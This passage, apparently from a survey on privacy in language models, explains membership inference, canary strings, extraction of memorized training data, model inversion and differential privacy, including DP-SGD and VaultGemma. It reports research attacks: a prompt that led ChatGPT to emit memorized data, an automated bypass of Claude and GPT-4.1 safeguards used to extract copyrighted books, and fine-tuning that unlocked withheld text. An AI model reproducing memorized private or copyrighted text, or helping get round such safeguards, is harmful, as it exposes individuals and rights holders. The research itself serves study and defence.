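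Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, used a similar method on medical text. They identified 42.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 1% in a test on a small Llama model fine-tuned on a collection of clinical notes. On a second collection, of synthetic notes, they identified 8.2%. Both methods need the model's probability for every token of a text the attacker supplies, so they don't work on a service that returns only generated text. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' notes and publishes the parameters, an attacker can compute these probabilities and use either method.

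### Benchmarks that mostly tested dates

Several earlier papers had reported much better results on language models trained on web text. The researchers didn't know exactly what was in the training data, so they treated old texts as members and texts written after the model's training as non-members. An attack can score well on such a collection just by telling old texts from new ones.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, demonstrated this with "blind" methods that never query a model. One popular collection, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. Simply checking whether a text mentioned any date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. The best real attack had found 43.2%. A classifier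 that looked at which words a text contained did better still:

| Collection | False-positive rate | Members found by best attack | Members found by blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Captions of web images | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier years against one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

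Even a one-month gap produced detectable differences between papers. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a tag from a conference with a March deadline.

Nobody can tell from these collections whether the attacks detected any membership at all. The low scores on OLMo 2's matched pairs suggest that most of the apparent success came from differences between the texts. One remedy is to run the same test on a model that trained on none of the texts and count only the improvement over that result, as *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does.

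### Why a high score is not proof

The novelist in court has a harder problem than the researchers, because she has to show that the model would rarely have behaved as it did if it had not trained on her book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that she can't, because the direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the book, and an outsider has neither the data nor the money to do that.

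An author could compare her book with newer ones, but that would test when the books were written rather than whether the model was trained on hers. She could use only texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, but that rules out most books, and the developer may have stopped collecting books long before that date. Or she could compare the published book with her unpublished drafts, as some researchers have proposed.

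Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the drafts by supposing that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Suppose a developer removes every Harry Potter novel from its training data but keeps the reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with the name Leo Osborne, so the test will wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the novels.

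The OLMo 2 experiment shows that this kind of influence can be large. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted also became more probable, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. Their average log-probability per token rose by 0.042, while inserting a paper once added a further 0.023. What counts as a member can also be unclear. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that common definitions based on overlapping words can label a passage a non-member even though the model can complete it.

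Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing when the text is ordinary and the training data is secret. The tests still have a use, because a high score can help an author decide which developer to investigate. A court can then settle the matter directly by ordering the developer to disclose its data.

### Planted strings

An author who prepares before publishing can get proper proof. She makes a list of N random strings, picks one by lot, and hides it in her web page where only automated collectors are likely to find it. Later she measures the suspected model's loss on every string in the list and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the planted string, it has no reason to favor it over the others, so:

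probability that the planted string ranks among the lowest k ≤ k / N

With 1,000 strings, the planted one has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first by luck. The test doesn't require retraining the model or knowing what else it was trained on. The guarantee holds only if whoever planted the string chose it at random and the string had no other influence on the training data. A meaningless string meets the second condition better than a novel does, because reviews of a novel can also end up in the training data.

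The guarantee limits false accusations, but the test may still miss a model that trained on the string. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for random-looking codes already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect codes that occurred at least 90 times. A news site could reach that number by putting the same string on many pages.

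Testing is much harder for the author of a single book. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted sequences in books used to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They couldn't detect sequences repeated 100 times in a book. Sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, but they add 100,000 tokens to the book, which is about the length of the average book in the collection. A developer who removes repeated passages could also delete the planted sequences.

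Wei and colleagues also tried a less conspicuous mark, replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) instead hides a statistical watermark in a dataset by rewriting it, then looks for the watermark in the text a fine-tuned model produces. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, and marking about half of the training data was enough to give a clear signal.

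Reproducing a planted string proves only that a model trained on some text containing it. BIG-bench, a set of tests for language models, includes a unique string in its files so that developers can filter them out. According to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of GPT-4 could both reproduce it. That alone doesn't show that they trained on the test files, because other web pages quote the string. The GPT-4 version also recalled large parts of some of the tests, which is better evidence that it trained on the files. An author has to plant the string before a developer collects the text, so the method can't help with books already in a training set.

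## Reconstructing training data from a model's outputs

In extraction, the attacker has only part of a record, or none of it, and tries to get the rest from the model, whereas someone running a membership test already has the complete record. For example, if a hospital trains a language model on its letters to patients, an outsider could type the first line of a letter to a particular patient, and the model might continue with that patient's real diagnosis.

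### The probability of a continuation

To measure extraction, researchers usually cut a passage of training data in two. The first part is the *prefix* and the second is the *suffix*, or target continuation. They are often 50 tokens each. The researchers give the model the prefix and calculate the probability that it produces exactly the suffix, token by token:

P(suffix | prefix) = q(s₁ | prefix) × q(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × q(s₃ | prefix, s₁, s₂) × …

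Each q is the model's probability for the correct next token. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 96%, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. At 90% per token, it falls to 0.5%.

An outsider who sees only text can't calculate this, but can keep asking. If the suffix has probability p on each independent attempt, then over n attempts:

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300.

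Many studies try to extract a passage only once, with the model always picking its most likely next token. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method can miss text that the model is able to reproduce. Given a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix. But picking the most likely token each time led to a slightly different version, which the usual test would have recorded as a failure. Including that version and one other near-copy raises the chance of producing the original suffix or something very close to it to at least 35.8%.

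### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a language model can memorize individual passages even when its average loss on its training data is almost the same as on new text. Many researchers around 2020 had assumed from this small difference, about 10% for GPT-2, that large language models barely memorized their training data. The team generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 samples to which it gave a suspiciously high probability compared with a reference such as another model. OpenAI helped them check the samples, and more than 600 were word-for-word copies of training data.

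One sample from GPT-2 contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. This person had put the details online as the contact for a software project, so they weren't secret, but GPT-2 could repeat them in any setting. Some of the extracted passages each appeared in only one training document, although OpenAI went through the data about 12 times during training.

The confirmed samples amounted to about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Later researchers who prompted models with real prefixes from the training data could recover around 1%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, investigated this gap using nine models with public training data. They prompted each model with random snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens and searched the training data for matches of at least 50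 tokens. Each model produced between about 365,000 and 2.9 million different matching strings. The older attack's inventors had greatly underestimated its success because they checked the results by hand.

Nasr and colleagues found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT, which had at first appeared to leak almost nothing, stop behaving like an assistant and produce memorized text 150 times as often. They spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 training examples, which they confirmed by finding the same text in nine terabytes of web data. The prompt didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, but its success with ChatGPT showed that training a model to be a polite assistant doesn't remove what it has memorized.

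### What makes a model memorize

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that earlier estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%. Three factors account for much of the variation.

Models are more likely to reproduce text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. But models also memorize some rare sequences. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared memorized sequences that appeared more than five times with those that appeared five times or fewer. Training on other text hardly disturbed the rare sequences, but it kept pushing the model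 away from the frequent ones, so the model needed repetition to retain them. The study examined only 32 sequences of each kind per model, so this explanation is still tentative.

A model's size also affects how much memorized training data it outputs. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the RedPajama model with 3 billion parameters produced 1.6 million different memorized strings, and the version with 7 billion produced 2.9 million.

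A longer prefix makes the original continuation more likely, probably because fewer other continuations fit. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, confirmed this with prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. They also found that putting another document before the prefix, as a chatbot does when it looks something up before answering, reduced extraction overall. Many passages remained extractable, however, and a few became extractable only with the added document. They counted a passage as extractable if its continuation had a probability above about 1 in 9 million, so many of these passages would rarely appear in practice.

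### Extracting whole books

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether someone could extract entire books from commercial models. They tried thirteen books, eleven still in copyright in the United States, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards with an automated method.

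The researchers counted only passages that matched the book almost word for word, in the right order, for at least 100 words. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
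| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*, the only other in-copyright book recovered almost whole, and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but it may have memorized more.

Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that an open Llama model was known to have memorized, and they reported their best run for each model, so readers can infer little from the table about an ordinary novel. The settings also differed between models, so the models can't be ranked fairly. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and couldn't get any model to continue even its opening. They ran the experiments in August and September 2025, so the results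 don't cover newer models.

### Fine-tuning on another author's books

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, March 2026) reported that fine-tuning can bring out memorized text that a model normally withholds. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, using only Haruki Murakami's books. When given summaries of books by 32 other authors, the models reproduced parts of those books, including one unbroken run of more than 460 words. The models could not have learned this text from Murakami's novels, so they must have memorized it during earlier training. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories brought out much less memorized text.

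The paper claims that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) argues that this figure is invalid because it counts every run of five words that matches any part of the book, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can match by chance. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the wording, from which a good model could rebuild short phrases. Even after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the researchers had described as near-zero extraction. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine.

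In the paper's tests on other authors, the average score was 48.5%, but 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, which covered roughly 2.7% of the text. Long runs covered much more of a few books, including 68.9% of *Coraline* with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues also scored books against outputs about unrelated books and got an average of 11.1%, so chance overlap can't explain the whole score. But those outputs didn't start from a summary of the book they were scored on, so the comparison can't show how much the summaries contributed to the score. Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would show that.

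The method is useful as evidence of what the models have memorized, but it is impractical for pirating novels. Writing the summaries requires a copy of the book, and Cooper estimates that generating the text for the 81 books with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500.

### Telling memorized text from predictable text

A model can also produce text it never trained on. It can finish a common phrase, and Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that it can finish a passage that counts as absent from its training data. Some people conclude that a matching output is weak evidence of memorization.

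Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, argue that whether reproducing a passage is evidence of memorization depends on how often the model would produce similar text it had not seen. They begin with a deliberately trivial test, asking a model to repeat passages in the prompt. It repeated 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of new ones, so success at this task is not evidence of memorization.

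Their method collects N new passages, called controls, that resemble the suspected passage in source, format and length. It calculates the probability of each continuation in the same way, then finds:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

As with planted strings, the ranking limits false claims. With 999 controls, a passage that was not in the training data has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of outscoring them all. The researcher can instead choose an acceptable false-positive rate first, then use the controls to set the score a passage has to beat.

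Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended:

| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate from new passages | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

In the training passages alone, measured memorization is ten times as high with the short suffixes as with the long ones, but predictable text could account for about a quarter of the short-suffix result. The false-positive rate for the long suffixes is based on a single match, in a passage that turned out not to be new.

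This weakens earlier claims based on short matches, including the 85–90% figure, but not those based on long passages. Nasr and colleagues had chosen their 50-token minimum after finding that, apart from quotations, news articles written later never shared a sequence of more than 25 tokens with the training data. The results also answer the objection about unseen text, since a model can predict some of it but very rarely produces 50 tokens of it exactly.

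The weak point is the choice of controls. Comparing older Wikipedia entries with newer ones repeats the design that misled researchers in the membership tests. More has been written about older events, which could make passages about them easier to predict. This is unlikely to make a model produce 50 exact tokens, but it could matter when the evidence is a small difference in probability. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how closely the controls match the passages being tested.

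They also used Llama 3.1 70B to compare whole books with newer ones by the same authors, such as *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's 2025 novel. They counted a 50-token suffix from the older book as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any in the new book, after removing the new book's quotations from older works. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*.

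However, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text *extractably memorized* only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a realistic number of queries would produce it. Memorized text that would take too many queries to extract is no use to a pirate, but it could still matter to a court that treats the model's parameters themselves as a copy.

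### Model inversion

*Model inversion* works backward from a model's output to a missing fact about a person or to an approximate likeness of them. Fredrikson and colleagues introduced it in 2014 with a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose depends on things like age, weight and certain genetic variants. An attacker who knows a patient's dose and everything except one variant can try each possible variant and see which best explains the dose:

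best guess = the variant v with the highest P(v) × P(actual dose | v, the patient's other details)

Here P(v) is how common variant v is. Suppose the model recommends 35 milligrams a week for a patient with one variant, 26 with another and 18 with a third. If the patient takes 19, they probably have the third variant, unless it is very rare.

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used a face-recognition model's confidence scores to reconstruct faces. Starting with a person's name, they repeatedly adjusted an image to raise the model's confidence that it showed that person. The resulting portrait was blurry and did not copy any training photograph, but the most skilled human judges could use it to pick the person out of a group up to 95% of the time.

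Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, objected in 2016 to calling the warfarin inference a leak of patients' records. The relationship between genes and dose holds for people in general, like the link between a rash and a disease in the previous section, and removing one patient's record from the training data would barely change the inference.

McSherry's objection is persuasive for warfarin. The patient may still be harmed when someone works out their genes, but the remedy is to control who can see the dose and the other details, or what they may do with them. The objection is weaker for faces, because the model can recognize a particular person, and an attacker can recover their portrait, only if the developer trained the model on photographs of them. Attackers can also reconstruct records from the updates that participants send in federated learning, a separate problem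 with its own defences.

### Deduplication, filters and unlearning

Since repetition increases memorization, developers can remove repeated text before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in 2022 that this made models produce memorized text about ten times less often. But deduplication doesn't always help. Nasr and colleagues extracted 1.28 million distinct strings from a Pythia model trained on ordinary data and 1.31 million from a version trained on deduplicated data. The second model went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which reintroduced some repetition. Removing duplicate documents also doesn't remove a paragraph quoted in many documents, and no form of deduplication protects the rare sequences that a model memorizes anyway.

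An output filter compares a model's answer with a list of protected texts and blocks close matches. Google uses one with Gemini. When Liu and colleagues queried Gemini, it sometimes returned an empty response with the title of the matching book. A filter can miss a translation or a lightly reworded copy, and it won't block a private phone number that isn't on the list. It also offers no protection once a developer publishes the model's parameters, because users can run the model without it. If the filter names the text it blocked, as Gemini's did, it confirms that the provider has a copy or some record of that text.

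Unlearning is meant to remove the text from the model itself. The surest way is to retrain the model without it, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods adjust the existing parameters. Eichin and colleagues removed memorized sequences from Pythia models by changing a small set of influential parameters, but they knew in advance which sequences to target. A developer may not know every place where a person's details appear in the training data.

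Unlearning is also hard to confirm, because a model can stop producing a text while still retaining it. Liu and colleagues tested several books on Llama 3.1 405B. The original model scored up to 92% on their five-word measure. The version trained as an assistant scored 10.5% to 24.5%, and fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised its scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The measure exaggerates how much of each book the model reproduced, but a developer who had checked only the assistant's answers would have missed most of what the model could still produce.

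## Differential privacy and what it costs

Deduplication, filters and unlearning each stop some attacks, but a developer who relies on them can't tell how well a better attack would do. Differential privacy sets a limit that holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. A procedure that turns data into a result, such as a published statistic or a trained model, is differentially private if it limits how much any one record can affect that result. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006.

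Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. Let M be a procedure that makes random choices, so running it twice on the same data can give different results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

Pr is the probability over M's random choices, and e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can raise the probability of a result. One record can multiply that probability by at most 1.11 when epsilon is 0.1, by 2.72 when it is 1, and by 2,981 when it is 8.

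Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding the limit set by epsilon. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends keeping delta below 1/n, where n is the number of records. With a delta of 1/n, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen record in full and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy, even with an epsilon of 0.

### Hiding one patient in a count

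Suppose a hospital has 120 patients with flu and wants to publish that number. Someone who knows every other patient's diagnosis could work out the last one by subtraction. To prevent this, the hospital can use the *Laplace mechanism*, which adds a random number x to the count. The probability density of x is (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), so values further from zero are less likely.

The true count is 120 with the last patient and 119 without them. The density at a published number y is therefore (ε/2)e^(−ε|y − 120|) with the patient and (ε/2)e^(−ε|y − 119|) without them. The distances from y to 120 and to 119 differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε, which satisfies the definition with a delta of 0.

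The noise has an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.5, the published count is off by 2 on average and by less than 6 about 95% of the time. The typical error is the same for a village clinic as for a national health service, because one person changes either count by at most 1. Researchers call this maximum change the *sensitivity*.

Averages need much less noise. If n people each have a value between 0 and 1, and n is public, one person can change the average by at most 1/n, so the average size of the noise is 1/(εn). At ε = 0.5, that is 0.02 for 100 people and 0.000002 for a million. A hospital can therefore publish accurate averages with strong privacy for large groups, but not for small ones.

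The hospital may also want to round the result or replace a negative count with zero. Neither step weakens the guarantee, because no calculation on the output can reduce its privacy without using the original data again. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) call this immunity to post-processing in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*.

### What an attacker can still learn

In a membership test, let S be the set of results that lead the attacker to call a record a member. If D contains the record and D′ doesn't, then Pr[M(D) is in S] is the true-positive rate and Pr[M(D′) is in S] is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives:

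true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The limit holds for any S the attacker chooses, so it applies to LiRA and every other membership test. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) give a related limit in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. When delta is 0, an attacker who starts with even odds has at most a 1/(1 + e^−ε) chance of guessing correctly.

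| Epsilon | Most members an attack can find at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest chance of a correct guess from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | no limit | 99.97% |

At epsilon 8, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives a second limit of 99.97%, which barely restricts the probability.

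Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour's record was used to train the HIV clinic's model. At epsilon 1, no output from the model can raise that estimate above 2.7%. In the earlier LiRA example, one observed loss multiplied the odds of membership by 16, which could not happen with a model trained with an epsilon below about 2.8 and a delta of 0.

### Why large epsilons often work anyway

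Companies often use epsilons of 7 or more. Lowy and colleagues note that models trained at epsilon 8 or above have resisted the best membership attacks in experiments. The formal guarantee covers the worst possible dataset and an attacker who knows every record except one, while real attackers usually know much less.

An attacker's prior knowledge affects how much the flu count reveals. At epsilon 8, the noise changes the count by only 0.125 on average. An attacker who knows that 119 other patients have flu will therefore see a number close to 119 or 120 and be almost certain whether the last patient has it. The same number reveals very little to an attacker who knows only that between 100 and 140 other patients have flu.

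Lowy and colleagues modelled an attacker who knows a pool of people, half of whom were randomly chosen for the dataset. They studied a standard procedure that picks one option from a list, favouring the better ones. For some pools, an epsilon of 7.5 gave people as much protection from this attacker as an epsilon of 0.1 gives them from the worst-case attacker.

The ordinary proof of differential privacy doesn't establish that a large epsilon protects people. At an epsilon of 7.5, it allows the attacker it considers to be nearly certain whether someone's record was in the training data. The stronger result assumes limits on what attackers know, but a relative or a data broker may know more. Experiments don't settle the matter either. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested a membership attack that uses a model's parameters and concluded that developers can't assume a large epsilon has a practical benefit.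 A developer who chooses an epsilon of 8 is relying mainly on the failure of the attacks tried so far.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

A developer could train a model normally and then add noise to its parameters, but nobody knows how to calculate a useful limit on how much one record affects the parameters of a large network. Abadi and colleagues instead control each record's influence during training. Their method, *DP-SGD*, changes how the training algorithm makes each adjustment to the parameters. An adjustment normally follows a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss changes with each parameter. One step of DP-SGD works like this:

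1. Pick a random batch, including each record independently with probability q.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length is more than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add bell-curve (Gaussian) noise with a standard deviation of σC to every number in the sum. Divide by the expected batch size L.
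5. Move the parameters in the direction opposite to the result, and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

In a model with two parameters and C set to 1, a record with gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a record with gradient (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, stays the same. No record can change the sum by more than a length of 1, just as no patient can change the flu count by more than 1, and the noise hides a change of that size.

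Clipping and noise both make the model less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which the best private models were 60% accurate at epsilon 1 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Getting above 80% took an epsilon of about 8. Models without this protection exceed 99%.

The loss of accuracy can also be uneven across groups. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) warns that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases. One likely reason is that records from small groups often have unusually large gradients, so clipping removes more of what the model could have learned from them.

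Noise is also a bigger problem in larger models. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) report in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* that the strongest effect the clipped gradients can have on a layer stays about the same as the layer gets wider, while the strongest effect of the noise grows with the square root of the width. Making a layer four times as wide therefore doubles the noise relative to the useful signal. The developer can compensate by doubling the batch size, since the noise in the averaged gradient is σC/L, but that takes more computing.

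### Adding up the cost of many releases

If the hospital published its flu count 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the results and remove most of the noise. Each release reduces privacy, and composition theorems bound the total loss. Under basic composition, k releases that are each (ε, δ)-private are together (kε, kδ)-private. A hundred counts, each with ε = 0.1, have a total ε of 10.

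This is pessimistic because it assumes that every release reveals as much as possible in the same direction. Random noise will sometimes make a person look more likely to be in the data and sometimes less. In 2010, Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved an *advanced composition* theorem that takes account of this. If the hospital accepts an extra delta of δ′, the total epsilon is at most:

ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

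For 100 counts, each with an epsilon of 0.1, and a δ′ of 0.00001, the total epsilon is 4.80 + 1.05, or about 5.9. When the epsilon for each release is small, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases.

DP-SGD releases a noisy gradient at every step, so its privacy guarantee depends on the total privacy loss across all steps. Abadi and colleagues considered 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, a σ of 4 and a delta of 0.00001. Advanced composition gave an epsilon of 9.34, while their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26 for the same training. The moments accountant gives a much tighter bound on the total because it tracks the whole distribution of possible privacy losses instead of a single limit for each step.

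### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee with an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words of English.

Google trained the model for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with an average of 517,989 sequences in each batch. That is about 53 trillion tokens, or around four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. The batches were this large because Google's main finding about private training is that a developer should use a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual.

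The delta looks slightly too large because it exceeds one divided by the number of training sequences. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, which gives 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹. But unlike the random publication described earlier, Gaussian noise doesn't suddenly expose a whole record. The same training also satisfies the definition with a smaller delta and a somewhat larger epsilon.

The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of two models trained without differential privacy, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

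| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design and training data. Google found no memorized text when it prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training passages, but it found some in every other Gemma model it tested.

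Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, 2026) asked models to write Wikipedia articles and checked the claims against the real articles. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. The articles all dated from after 2020, so GPT-2 can't have trained on them, though VaultGemma probably did. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7% but below Gemma 3's 51.9%.

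A separate experiment trained a small pre-trained GPT-2 model on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With noise set for an epsilon of 13 or below, it learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times per pass. The test was small, with only five facts at each frequency, and VaultGemma's huge batches let it learn some facts at epsilon 2. Still, the result suggests why a hospital with a modest dataset might find private training disappointing.

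VaultGemma seems to have had no larger successor by late 2026. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind it, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters, but VaultGemma is the only privately pre-trained model it names. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example in September, and the largest models in Wang and colleagues' October experiments were versions of GPT-2. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June talk by VaultGemma developer Sinha (2026), concentrated on fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning protects only the data that a company adds, and it doesn't remove other people's details that the original model may already have memorized.

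### One sequence is not one person

A guarantee for one record gives weaker protection to someone with several. Changing k records is like making k single changes in a row, so epsilon becomes kε, and delta grows too. For VaultGemma, this rule gives the following limits at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Sequences containing a person's data | Epsilon for that person | Most members an attack can find |
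|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 54.6% |
| 3 | 6 | no useful limit |

A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, which makes its epsilon 196. One person's forum posts over several years may add up in the same way. VaultGemma probably wouldn't reproduce the novel or the posts, given the results of Google's memorization test, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

Even a short document may have less protection than the stated epsilon implies. Google included some documents in the training data up to seven times, though it used most sources fewer than three times. Each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee, so the rule gives an epsilon of 14 for a document with seven copies.

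A developer can instead define a record as everything one person contributed, and clip that person's total influence. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of VaultGemma, say this would be better when the developer knows which data belongs to whom. A hospital usually knows this, but a developer who collects web pages usually doesn't, and a page by one person often contains facts about others. Protecting everything a person contributed also requires more noise, which reduces accuracy unless the data comes from many more people.

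### Checking the guarantee with an audit

A proof gives an upper limit on epsilon, provided that the software does what the proof assumes. An audit attacks the trained model and calculates a lower limit from the results. Leaving out delta, the attack bound rearranges to:

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

If an attack finds 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, epsilon must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0, so a developer's claim that epsilon is 2 would be wrong.

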